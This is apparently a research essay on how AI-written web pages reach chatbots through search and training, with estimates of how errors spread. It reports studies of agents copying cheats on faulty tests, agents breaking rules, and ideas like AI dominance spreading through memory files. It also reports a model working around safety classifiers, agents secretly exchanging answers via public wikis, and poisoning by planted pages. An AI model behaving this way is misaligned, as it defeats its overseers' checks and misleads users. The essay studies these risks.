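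News about what happened to others is more like what an agent could find on a web page. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required suppliers to have a certificate, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Under weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, but 92% after learning that another company had been fined. Gemini 3 Flash went from 12% to 80%.

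Learning that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect. It significantly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok. Some models already complied so rarely that their rates could not fall much further. Still, the results suggest that an account of a shortcut could discourage imitation if it also reported a penalty.

### Descriptions of how models behave

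There is much less evidence on pages that describe the model reading them. Liu and colleagues found that an explicit description of harmful behaviour could replace the examples in their prompts. But a prompt that gives a model a character to play is quite different from a web page about how a model tends to act. Grok 4 did use a page about itself when it took its surname from a meme it had found online, but this changed an answer about its name, and no one has shown that the meme affected its conduct in other tasks.

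*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that lead agents to pass them on, provides some indirect evidence. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts and kept the ones that spread best among agents. The surviving prompts often used language about consciousness, persistence and resonance, and some cast the agent as the keeper of an important cultural memory, though these themes did not seem strictly necessary for an idea to spread. Agents with no existing task or identity were more susceptible. Text that tells an agent what it is may therefore have more influence when the context contains little else about the agent's identity.

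It is unclear whether reading a description of its model's behaviour would make an agent more or less likely to behave that way. An agent that reads that its model often cheats on faulty tests might take this as permission to cheat, or it might be more careful not to.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) puts the site's reported agent sign-ups at more than 1.5 million by 2 February 2026. Meta acquired Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Agents there read public text by strangers, which makes the site more like the open web than a laboratory team.

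*MoltNet* (2026) covers the activity of 148,000 agents over one month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from the personas in their profiles. Agents also converged on each community's conventions. Hostile posts early in a thread were followed by more conflict in the replies, though agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to drop out instead.

By contrast, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents did not robustly adapt to the community despite sustained interaction. Both findings could be partly right, since an agent with a hostile thread in its context may match the tone without carrying it into the next thread. That would not explain why agents in *MoltNet* moved further from their personas the more they interacted, unless saved memories or a change of subject contributed.

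This evidence concerns AI-written text in general, and influence is hard to study on the site. A contentious subject can cause both the hostile opening posts and the hostile replies. People may also have directed some of the accounts, a problem that *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) addresses. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), earlier research found that rapid growth soon gave way to spam and falling engagement.

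Agents may also differ before they read anything. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case in which misconduct seemed to spread through a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they had already been exploring ways to cheat. Similarly, an agent that finds a page about bypassing tests may have searched for one.

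### Subliminal learning

Training a model on text can also transmit a trait that the text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained another copy, the student, on the results. The student often became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

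van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found that it varied greatly. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the model Qwen2.5 named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. Some animals became less popular after the same procedure, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

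In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They found that the trait passed on best when this set was of intermediate size, and not at all when they trained the full model. Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their replication does not answer this objection. It is unclear whether the objection applies to Cloud and colleagues' tests on OpenAI models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

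The context also mattered. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same prompt and in 13.0% when given no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

The teacher and student begin as the same model, so these experiments are evidence about same-model text. But they concern the training loop, where each student trained on about 10,000 examples, and they give no reason to expect that an innocuous page would pass on a hidden trait to an instance that only reads it. Traits may still pass between agents that exchange text. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which an agent could shift the dispositions of others through this kind of influence without either side noticing.

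### What could outlast a session

Without retraining, an effect can outlast a session only if some text reaches a later context. The agent could save it in a memory file, publish it where another instance will find it, or leave it in files that other agents use.

Vaid tested the first of these. Agents solved one problem with a faulty test and then received another of the same kind, along with an empty team file. Within a single conversation, where the earlier text was still in the context, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance could explain.

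Ideas last longer if they come with a reason to save them. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' main experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one of them had a prompt designed to spread an idea. An agent counted as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted the belief that AI should dominate humans, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models did not. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. In a second experiment, agents met briefly in a chain and lost their context between meetings, but ideas still spread through memory and configuration files.

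These results probably overstate what an ordinary web page could do. The researchers had selected the prompts for their ability to spread. In the main experiment, they also warned agents that their context was about to be erased and gave them a last chance to write to memory. A brief warning about such ideas in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

Published output and changed files can reach agents that never saw the original page. If an agent working on a shared project adds a settings file that hides failed tests, every agent that later works on the project may treat the file as normal, whichever model it runs on. In all these cases the disposition depends on both the model and its saved text, so deleting the text should remove the disposition. Training on the text could make the change more durable. Vaid calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat causes lasting misalignment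 if it enters a shared memory or a training set.

### A direct test

None of these experiments let agents find web pages written by their own model and then measured the agents' behaviour, and perhaps no published study has done so. Vaid's programming problems would suit such a study. Agents would search a stored copy of the web for help, and software would add one randomly chosen page to each agent's results, always at the same rank.

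Researchers could make the pages realistic by asking instances that had cheated to write up their solutions as blog posts. One version would contain only the code, another would add that a reviewer had accepted it, and a third would leave out the code and describe how often this model takes such shortcuts. A neutral page on the same programming topic would serve as the control. Another company's model and a human programmer would write their own versions from the same facts, so that researchers could separate the effect of who wrote a page from the effect of what it says.

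The main analysis should include every agent, whether or not it opened the added page. Comparing only those that did would bring back the selection problem, because they may already have been looking for a way to cheat. After the first problem, each agent would get a second problem with a faulty test, then an unrelated temptation such as the purchasing rule in Okamoto and colleagues' study. Cheating on only the first problem would suggest imitation, while also breaking the purchasing rule would be evidence of a broader change. Repeating the later tasks in new sessions, with memory files kept for some agents and erased for others, would show whether the change lasted and whether it depended on saved text.

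Suppose 7% of agents in the neutral-page group cheat, which is the rate Vaid found for agents working alone. With about 300 agents in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 14%. If only half the agents opened the page, the same effect on those who read it would raise the group's rate to 10.5%, and each group would need about 1,000 agents for the same chance of detecting it.

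## How fast the loop runs compared with retraining

A web page can affect a chatbot's answers through search within days of publication, but it takes months to affect them through training. In 2026 tests with planted claims, some AI search tools cited a new page within an hour or a day, and others took several days. Recent models came out two to four months after their knowledge cutoff, the date their training text ends. Training may still affect more answers in the long run, because it also affects instances that never search. ChatGPT drafted the planted pages, and most of the tools ran on other models, so the tests mainly measured how fast tools pick up AI-written text in general, rather than text written by their own model.

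### From publication to first use

Publication is usually nearly instant. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to publish on 22 sites that AI search tools cite. On 18 of them, a new post passed review within minutes or with no visible delay. Some sites had other barriers; Reddit, for example, required a record of well-received posts.

Crawling and indexing take longer. Google says the whole process can take from a day or two to a few weeks for a new page, and advises site owners to wait at least a week before assuming something is wrong. Requesting a crawl several times does not speed it up, according to another Google help page.

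Site owners can notify Bing of a new page immediately through IndexNow, a system that several search engines share. Bing does not guarantee that it will crawl or index the page. But Madhavan reports in *IndexNow*, a presentation for Microsoft, that half of the newly indexed pages people click in Bing's results came through such notifications.

Ranking adds no fixed delay, so once a page is in the index, it can appear in the results for the next query it fits. A new page may have an advantage, since Madhavan describes Bing as focusing on fresh content over older content. But the blogger's pesto article would compete with years of other pages about pesto.

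### The invented concept

Southern (October 2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four English-web tools had cited a made-up concept within a week, while other topics mostly failed to catch on. The article covers the paper by Liu and colleagues, which gives a headline count of eight tools out of ten.

The researchers ran the test in April 2026. They chose nine sites that AI search tools often cite and published three articles on each, one per topic. One topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictitious technique for spacecraft fuel tanks that nobody had written about before. The articles contained invented details, such as a 94.7% improvement, that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They then asked ten AI search tools about all three topics every day.

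| Topic | Tools that cited an article within seven days | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only tools that cited an article on the topic, starting from the day of the first citation. Of all the answers that week, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

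Southern's four tools are ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity. The other four tools that cited the concept mainly serve Chinese users. Among the four English-web tools, only Perplexity cited the articles about programmers, and none cited the articles about the keyboard, so the summary is accurate for them.

Competition from other pages probably explains much of the difference between topics. A search for the Cactus Gravity Protocol could return little except the researchers' articles, whereas the web is full of opinions about AI and programmers. The keyboard was also made up, but the questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, so it competed with real keyboards. The researchers note that novelty, competition and question type varied together, so they cannot isolate one cause.

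A follow-up with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, reproduced the first result. The researchers published three posts about each topic, and within a week nine of the ten were cited by at least one tool. The exception was a storage box whose name the tools apparently misread. These names were new and had no competing pages, so the finding that other topics mostly failed applies to subjects that do have them.

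ByteDance's Doubao cited the concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin took three to five days. The fastest case came from a separate test in which the researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to publish posts about an invented imaging technique. The firm delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment, and Doubao cited one of them an hour later. This was a single purchase, so it shows how fast the route can be but not how fast it usually is.

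The choice of site also mattered. In another part of the study, the researchers published matched articles about little-known travel destinations on sites that the tools cited often and on sites they cited rarely or never. The often-cited site produced the first signal in all five pairs. The most successful rarely cited site needed 20 posts before any tool picked one up. Within a week, no tool had cited any of the 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site. The pesto blog is more like that site than like the popular platforms in the main test.

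### A test with 56 planted pages

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted 56 pages on subjects with little or no reliable information on the web. On one page, they claimed that small aircraft were always painted red and tied this to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. They put 20 pages on an established domain, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to find.

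Google indexed the pages in the first two groups within 48 hours. Crawlers associated with AI companies reached the established domain only after ten days. The researchers then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro daily until the results were fairly stable, on day 25. Their results therefore show how far the pages had spread by then, and the first citations may have come much earlier.

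On day 25, planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of 504 answers. The rate was 56% for pages on the established domain, 29% for submitted pages on new sites, and zero for pages on new sites that nobody had submitted. The groups covered different subjects, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Google notes that many hosting services submit lists of pages automatically, so a blogger's pages may be submitted without the blogger doing anything.

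This test also provides a little evidence about whether a model favors pages it wrote, because ChatGPT-5.2 wrote all 56 pages and was one of the three systems tested. Planted content appeared in 29.8% of ChatGPT's answers, the same as for Sonar Pro and slightly less than Gemini's 33.3%. ChatGPT therefore showed no obvious preference for its own pages, although the comparison is weak because the three systems use different search tools.

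### From data collection to release

The training route also begins with crawling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that its crawler, ClaudeBot, collects public pages for training. The company combines these pages with other datasets and synthetic text from other models, then removes duplicates and filters the text. Filtering could remove the pesto article. The company then trains the model on the remaining text, trains it further to behave as an assistant, tests it and releases it.

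Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and its system card is dated 1 September, so the stages after text collection took two to three months in total. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* dates the model's introduction to 3 September, about four months later. None of these sources dates the individual stages.

These gaps are the minimum delay, because a page published just after one training cutoff cannot be included until the next. An older version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists training cutoffs up to January 2026, and the current version gives June 2026 for the four newest models. If there was no cutoff in between, a page published on 1 February could not have influenced a Claude model through training until September, seven months later. A page published in mid-June could have done so after about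 eleven weeks.

Text from the last months before a training cutoff may also influence a model less. Anthropic distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. One model's training data ran to January 2026, but its reliable cutoff was August 2025.

### Model collapse

The best-known concern about the training loop is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output produce less and less varied text, until it no longer resembles the original training data. In Druck and Smith's summary, this happens because a finite sample never represents its source exactly and a model never learns its training data perfectly. Each generation inherits the previous one's errors and adds its own.

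Druck and Smith's example of a die repeatedly reweighted to match its last ten rolls shows how quickly variety can disappear. Two rolls of a fair die have a 5/6 chance of differing, or 83%. Each reweighting reduces this chance by a tenth on average, because two random draws from the ten recorded rolls have a one-in-ten chance of picking the same roll. After ten rounds, the expected chance is 83% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 29%.

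Keeping human data changes the outcome. If each new die were an equal mix of the last ten rolls and the original fair die, every number would always keep at least a 1-in-12 chance. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simplified model based on linear regression, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the error after n generations is

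first generation's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow.

Later work has qualified this result. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues also let data accumulate but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample, and quality declined slowly instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues argued from a simplified mathematical model that even a small share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

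Old human pages mostly stay online as new text is added, and developers filter what they collect, so training seems unlikely to cause total model collapse, which is a gradual loss of variety over many generations. But this gives little protection against a particular error, such as a false claim about pesto, which can enter a model's weights in one generation.

Druck and Smith suggest that retrieval could make collapse more dramatic, because an answer depends on a few documents instead of an entire training set. Collapse could also happen faster. If a round of publication and retrieval takes a week, about 20 rounds fit into the five months between Anthropic's two cutoffs. Real rounds would often take longer, because someone has to decide to publish each new answer.

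### When training catches up

Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a chatbot how long opened pesto keeps. From day 7, the blogger's article causes 100 wrong answers a day through retrieval. From day 270, a new model trained on the error gives another 400 wrong answers a day. (All these figures are invented.) Training catches up on the day t when both routes have caused the same total:

100 × (t − 7) = 400 × (t − 270)

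When the new model comes out, retrieval has caused 26,300 more wrong answers than training. Training then closes the gap by 300 a day, so the totals are equal 88 days later, on about day 358, at some 35,000 wrong answers each.

| Delay before training has an effect | Wrong answers a day through training | Day when training catches up | Total for each route by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 days | 400 | 358 | 35,100 |
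| 212 days | 400 | 280 | 27,300 |
| 126 days | 400 | 166 | 15,900 |
| 270 days | 200 | 533 | 52,600 |
| 270 days | 100 | never | – |

The page published on 1 February had a delay of 212 days, and GPT-6 Astra was introduced 126 days after its cutoff. With these shorter delays, training catches up months earlier than in the first case.

The daily rates are much harder to estimate than the delays. Retrieval affects an answer only if the instance searches, finds the page and relies on it. Training can affect every answer, but a model is unlikely to learn much from one blog post in its vast training data. A rate of 400 a day is plausible only if the error appears on many pages or the model already tended to make it. The calculation also assumes a constant retrieval rate, which could fall if the page lost its search ranking or rise if more pages repeated the error.

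In the first case, the error also has to persist in the model for 88 days after release. Companies now replace models quickly, and Anthropic already lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the successor to the model it released in September. But both have a June 2026 cutoff, so they probably share much of their training text, and an error could carry over to the successor.

### Persistence and correction

AI tools can keep citing an error for a while after its source is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after day 11. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the invented concept until the experiment ended on day 15, and several other tools cited some occasionally. The researchers suggest that the tools were using cached copies or outdated indexes. Copies on other sites would last longer, because each has a different owner.

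Even so, errors in retrieved text can be corrected fairly quickly. The blogger can change the figure, or a search engine can demote the whole site, as Google apparently did with Grokipedia. Either step can take effect within days or weeks without any change to the model.

An error in the weights normally remains until the developer trains the model again. Deleting the blog post doesn't correct the model, and the next model may learn the same error if the developer reuses an older crawl. The developer can add an instruction about an error it knows of, but nobody is likely to report a wrong storage time for pesto.

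Retrieval can correct errors in the weights as well as spread them. The models in *ClashEval* rarely kept a wrong answer when they were given a correct document. If the café owner's chatbot has learned "three weeks" but finds a page that gives five days, it will probably answer five days. But it has to run a search first, and it is less likely to do so if it seems to know the answer already.

### How the two loops join

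Pages that spread an error through retrieval can later become training text. Suppose the new model in the pesto example has its cutoff on day 180, by which time retrieval has caused 17,300 wrong answers. If people publish one in a thousand of them, about 17 new pages repeat the blogger's claim of "three weeks". The developer's software may remove exact copies, but it would be harder to detect that 17 differently worded pages repeat one claim.

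The new model may then answer "three weeks" without searching, and people will publish some of those answers too. When an instance does search, it finds pages that match what it learned in training, although both come from the same chat. Deleting the blogger's article at this stage would leave the error in the model and on the other pages.

Anthropic trains its models on public web pages, and its chatbots search the web, so an error on a web page could reach both a chatbot's answers and a later model's weights. But researchers appear not to have published a case that traces a single error from an answer to a web page, then into another instance's answer and finally into a later model's weights. Developers could look for such a case by planting harmless claims like those of Liu and colleagues and testing later models with search switched off.

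### Speed of changes in conduct

The evidence on speed covers facts and, to a small extent, opinions. Liu and colleagues and Guerra and colleagues measured whether tools cited a page or repeated its claims. Neither team tested whether a page changed how an agent carried out a task. Vaid's agents copied cheats within a few rounds, but they found them in a shared folder, with no crawling or ranking in between. It is therefore unknown how soon a web page describing a bypassed check would affect agents that search the web. This would probably take at least as long as it takes a fact to reach a tool's answers, because the page has to pass through the same index and an agent then has to act on it.

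Training could also pass on behaviour, and subliminal learning suggests that the text need not describe the trait. However, developers test a new model's behaviour before they release it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated behaviour audit and monitored the model's use inside the company. The monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined. Such tests could catch a broad change in behaviour that came from training data. But a model can retrieve web pages published after it has passed its tests and been released, and the developer may learn of their effect only by monitoring the model in use.

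## When the loop grows and when it dies out

Whether the retrieval loop spreads an error depends on how many new pages each page with the error leads to. Epidemiologists use the letter R for the equivalent number in a disease, the average number of people one patient infects. For web pages, a simple version is

R = n × a × p × s

Here n is the number of answers for which an instance retrieves the page while it is online, and a is the chance that one of these answers adopts the feature, such as "three weeks" for pesto. The variable p is the chance that someone publishes the answer, and s is the chance that a search engine indexes the new page and ranks it high enough for instances to read.

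Suppose instances retrieve the blogger's article for 5,000 answers, 40% of those answers use its figure, people publish one in a thousand of those, and 30% of the new pages rank well. Each page then leads to an average of R = 5,000 × 0.4 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.6 new pages that rank well. Each generation of pages is smaller than the last, and the chain has 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 pages on average, counting the blogger's. If instances retrieve each page for 20,000 answers instead, R is 2.4, and the number of pages grows until they fill the search results that instances read.

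### Which of the numbers are known

All these values are illustrative. The adoption rate has the most evidence. In *ClashEval*, models that would have answered correctly adopted a document's false answer in 31% to 63% of cases, though those models are now old. Druck and Smith found a 38.9% citation rate for self-authored articles, which is close to 0.4 and is the only one of these figures that covers text by the same model. However, a model can cite a page without adopting its claims.

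Tests with planted pages give a rough idea of s. Guerra and colleagues found planted content in 56% of answers when the pages were on an established domain, and in none when they were on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google. For an ordinary new blog, s could therefore be close to zero. A developer could count n in its own logs. The publication rate is harder to estimate, because it requires matching private chats with public pages, and a tenfold error in p changes R tenfold:

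| n | a | p | s | R | Average pages in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 2.4 | keeps growing |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 1.3 | keeps growing |

The last two rows leave out answers that would have contained the error anyway. In the earlier example based on *ClashEval*, 30% of instances answered "three weeks" without the article and 52% with it, so the article accounts for only 22 percentage points.

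### What the formula leaves out

The model keeps producing the error from its weights in new chats, and each published answer can start another chain. If ten pages arise this way and R is 0.6, the loop cannot sustain itself, but it still turns those ten pages into a total of 25.

The formula also counts an answer more than once when its search results include several pages with the error, although the answer can adopt the error only once. The 20,000 answers given while a page is online can therefore lead to at most 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 6 new pages, however many old pages they draw on. If each of those six pages had an independent 40% chance of passing on its figure, 95% of the answers that retrieved all six would contain it. For a single question, growth may therefore end before the pages fill the result slots, because nearly every answer already has the error.

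R is an average, so it can also hide large differences between pages. If one page in twenty led to 48 new ones and the others led to none, R would still be 2.4, but 95% of chains would stop at the first page. Someone who followed a handful of pages and saw them lead nowhere would therefore learn little about R. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulated attack on agents, found that a few agents did most of the spreading and that R fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out.

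A value of R calculated for one group can leave out feedback between groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. On average, a compromised networked agent compromises 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones, while a compromised isolated agent compromises 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but with both groups the number of compromised agents grows by about 9% per generation. An error could spread the same way between pages written by two companies' models if each model retrieves the other's text. R for same-model pages could then be below 1 while the error kept spreading.

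Correction affects R by limiting n, the number of answers that retrieve the article. If 100 answers a day retrieve the blogger's article, n reaches 5,000 after 50 days and 20,000 after 200. Deleting the article after 50 days would stop n at 5,000 and keep R at 0.6.

### Arguments that the route is serious

Druck and Smith warn that AI answers could stop reflecting the diversity of human thought and that the internet could converge on a single perspective, though they say they have not proved this is already happening. Their main argument is that models cite their own articles disproportionately, which would raise *a*. AI authorship in general was apparently not enough to make answers collapse. In one of their experiments, 39.7% of the original references were AI-written, yet only about 3% of the questions had collapsed answers before the first self-authored article arrived.

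Even if these articles owe their advantage to their fit with the question rather than to their author, a would not be lower, because the blogger's article fits the café owner's question too. In that case R could even be higher, if suitable pages by other authors also spread. But a could still be lower than these articles suggest, because most same-model pages an instance retrieves probably answer a somewhat different question and would not have this advantage.

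Yu and colleagues worry that stable accuracy hides the change. Hiding it could delay correction and so increase n, though it would not raise any term directly. They describe a two-stage collapse in which good AI-written pages first crowd out other sources and harmful pages then get in. But they tested the stages separately, starting both times from the same ten original pages per question. They never added harmful pages to a pool that good AI pages had already taken over, so the experiment does not show that the first stage leads to the second.

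Users lose little on questions with a single right answer if the answers stay correct. *Spiral of Silence* gives more reason for concern, because average accuracy hardly changed while the remaining errors became almost permanent. An operator could detect this by tracking source variety and the errors on individual questions.

The third argument is that a few models serve most users, so n is large for each of those models. Dustin Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, with 200 phrasings for each topic, and collected about 70 million claims. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave at least 18.7% less varied information than a Google search. The researchers warn of knowledge collapse, Peterson's term for the ideas in circulation progressively narrowing as people get their knowledge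 through AI.

The comparison with Google shows that models' answers are less varied, but not that the loop caused this. Evidence of change over time is mixed. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Qiu and colleagues found that diversity in real GPT usage fell suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed lower, but rose in other periods. A drop that coincides with a new version points to a change in the model more than to retrieval. Concentration can also speed up correction, because one company can demote a bad source for all its users.

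### Arguments that the loop limits itself

The sceptical case relies mostly on research into other questions. It starts with the fact that most chatbot answers stay private. If people publish one in ten thousand answers instead of one in a thousand, R falls from 2.4 to 0.24.

Agents, however, can publish without waiting for a person. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents working on what appears to have been a web research benchmark used public wikis to exchange answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). A moderator of DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for developers, cleaned up their posts on 2 June. Starting two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The company accepted that such incidents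 call for more openness (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

For these agents, p was evidently far higher than one in a thousand. We can infer less about s, because it is unclear how the agents converged on the same wiki. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* lists shared task inputs, independent discovery and an unrecognised communication channel as possible explanations. If the agents did not find one another's posts through search, ranking played no part.

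AI text is concentrated on sites with few links, which should lower s, but Visokay and colleagues found that its share has risen in every tier of sites. With the mix of pages held constant, the share rose after December 2021 by 24 percentage points in the two least connected tiers and by 16 points in the others.

Obscure pages are also more likely to be retrieved when a query has few good matches. AI search tools quickly found articles about an invented spacecraft technique because hardly anything else matched the name. Reuters reports that many of the sites OpenAI's agents allegedly used were obscure too, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. On a new blog, s may be close to zero for a common question about pesto but could be high for an unusual error message.

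Rankers that reject bad pages are another reason to expect a low R. The model ranker that Yu and colleagues tested kept out nearly all the deliberately misleading pages, but it may not have done so by recognising errors. About 38% of those pages were still correct, compared with 52% of the original pages, so a ranker that judged only correctness should have let many of them through. The tested ranker may have rejected them for their clickbait style or because they fit the question poorly. The blogger's article has neither problem, so it would not be rejected on those grounds. Yu and colleagues also consider model rankers too expensive for large search systems to rely on exclusively.

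### Whether human publishing is shrinking

New human-written pages can lower R by competing for the result slots. Suppose instances answer a question 20,000 times and 40 equally good pages compete for ten slots. Each page then appears in a quarter of the results, so n is 5,000 and R is 0.6. If the other terms stay fixed, having only 20 pages would raise n to 10,000 and R to 1.2, and R would pass 1 once fewer than about 24 pages competed, which is about 40% fewer than the original 40. An AI-written page that gives the right storage time competes just as well as a human-written one, so a fall in human publishing matters most if the pages that replace the human ones repeat the error.

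*'Doom Loop'* (Koebler, 2026) describes evidence that AI is weakening the incentive to publish. Microsoft executives testified that clicks from Bing to news sites had fallen by more than 90%, and an internal Microsoft document warned of a "doom loop" that would hurt both the company's models and the web. The evidence comes from a court filing in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, and the newspaper's lawyers, who wrote the filing, had reason to select the most damaging statements. The traffic figure also covers only one search engine and does not show how much publishers now write.

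The evidence for Wikipedia is more direct. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) model an archive that gains human contributions and the AI text that moderators let through, and loses items that become obsolete or disappear. They fitted the model separately to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT, and found that AI additions rose while human contributions fell. These are model estimates, not counts of human edits, and Wikipedia's volunteers have different motives from publishers who depend on advertising.

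Graphite's figures are not enough to settle the question for the wider web. The human-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, but the numbers of human and AI articles could both be rising or both be falling at about the same rate.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) casts more doubt on a general decline. It discusses a model in which a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and adds a little to shared medical knowledge, while an AI diagnosis only helps the patient. In the model, knowledge collapses only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. On the web, someone who writes about cooking for pleasure may carry on, while a site that depends on search traffic may close.

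Even a sharp fall in publishing would take time to affect search results for many topics, such as pesto, because old pages would stay online. The effect would come sooner for new products, software errors and current events, where older pages are of little use.

### Detection filters, varied results and origin labels

A filter that keeps AI-written pages out of the index lowers s. If R is 2.4, the filter must stop more than 58% of the new pages to bring R below 1. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's test on AI-written news sites, the detector Pangram caught about 69%, which would reduce R to 0.75. But the filter would miss pages that people write by hand from a chatbot's answer. If people wrote half of the new pages this way, R would still be about 1.6. Druck and Smith add that detectors are easy to fool and often fail on text from unfamiliar models, and that one missed page may be enough to cause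 collapse.

Yu and colleagues suggest checking pages before they enter the index and flagging fluent ones that give few sources. This might catch the pesto article, but also many legitimate recipes.

Search engines could instead vary their results by showing fewer pages that repeat one another. This lowers n once several pages contain the error, but has no effect when only one does. It could help that page, because an article that gives three weeks adds variety to nine that give five days. Druck and Smith also point out that agreement sometimes reflects real consensus, which may be hard for a search system to distinguish from copying.

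Origin labels could lower a. If the blogger's article said that a chatbot had written it and nobody had checked it, another instance could give it less weight. But people who publish unchecked text have little reason to say so, and rewording can remove a hidden watermark. Labeling text as the work of the agent's own model could have the opposite effect, since Liu, Wang and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 was more easily led by text marked as its own.

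### From uniform answers to simultaneous damage

Even if R is well above 1, the only result may be that every user gets the same list of Twitch streamers. Many agents could do the same damage at once only if they also had a harmful disposition, a shared trigger and the power to act, and if no check stopped them in time.

The timing of the damage affects whether anyone can respond. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of causing damage on any given day. If the agents are independent, about ten will do so each day. If they instead all cause damage only in response to an event that happens on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 act on the same day.

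Agents that rarely start harmful acts may still continue them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* tested four model set-ups, which did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks but in 40% to 95% of tasks where they took over another agent's unfinished harmful work. Each set-up also did more harm when taking over such work than when asked directly to do harm. The researchers inserted the work as the agent's own preceding activity, so a web page would probably influence an agent less.

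In some cases, agents could cause harm because of a false belief rather than a harmful disposition. If purchasing agents at many companies had read that an unsafe part was certified, they could all order it while trying to follow the rules.

An event that affects many agents at once, such as a faulty software update, could lead them all to search for the same fix. Without a shared trigger like this, agents would retrieve a page at different times and for different tasks, so the damage would be scattered and someone might notice the early cases.

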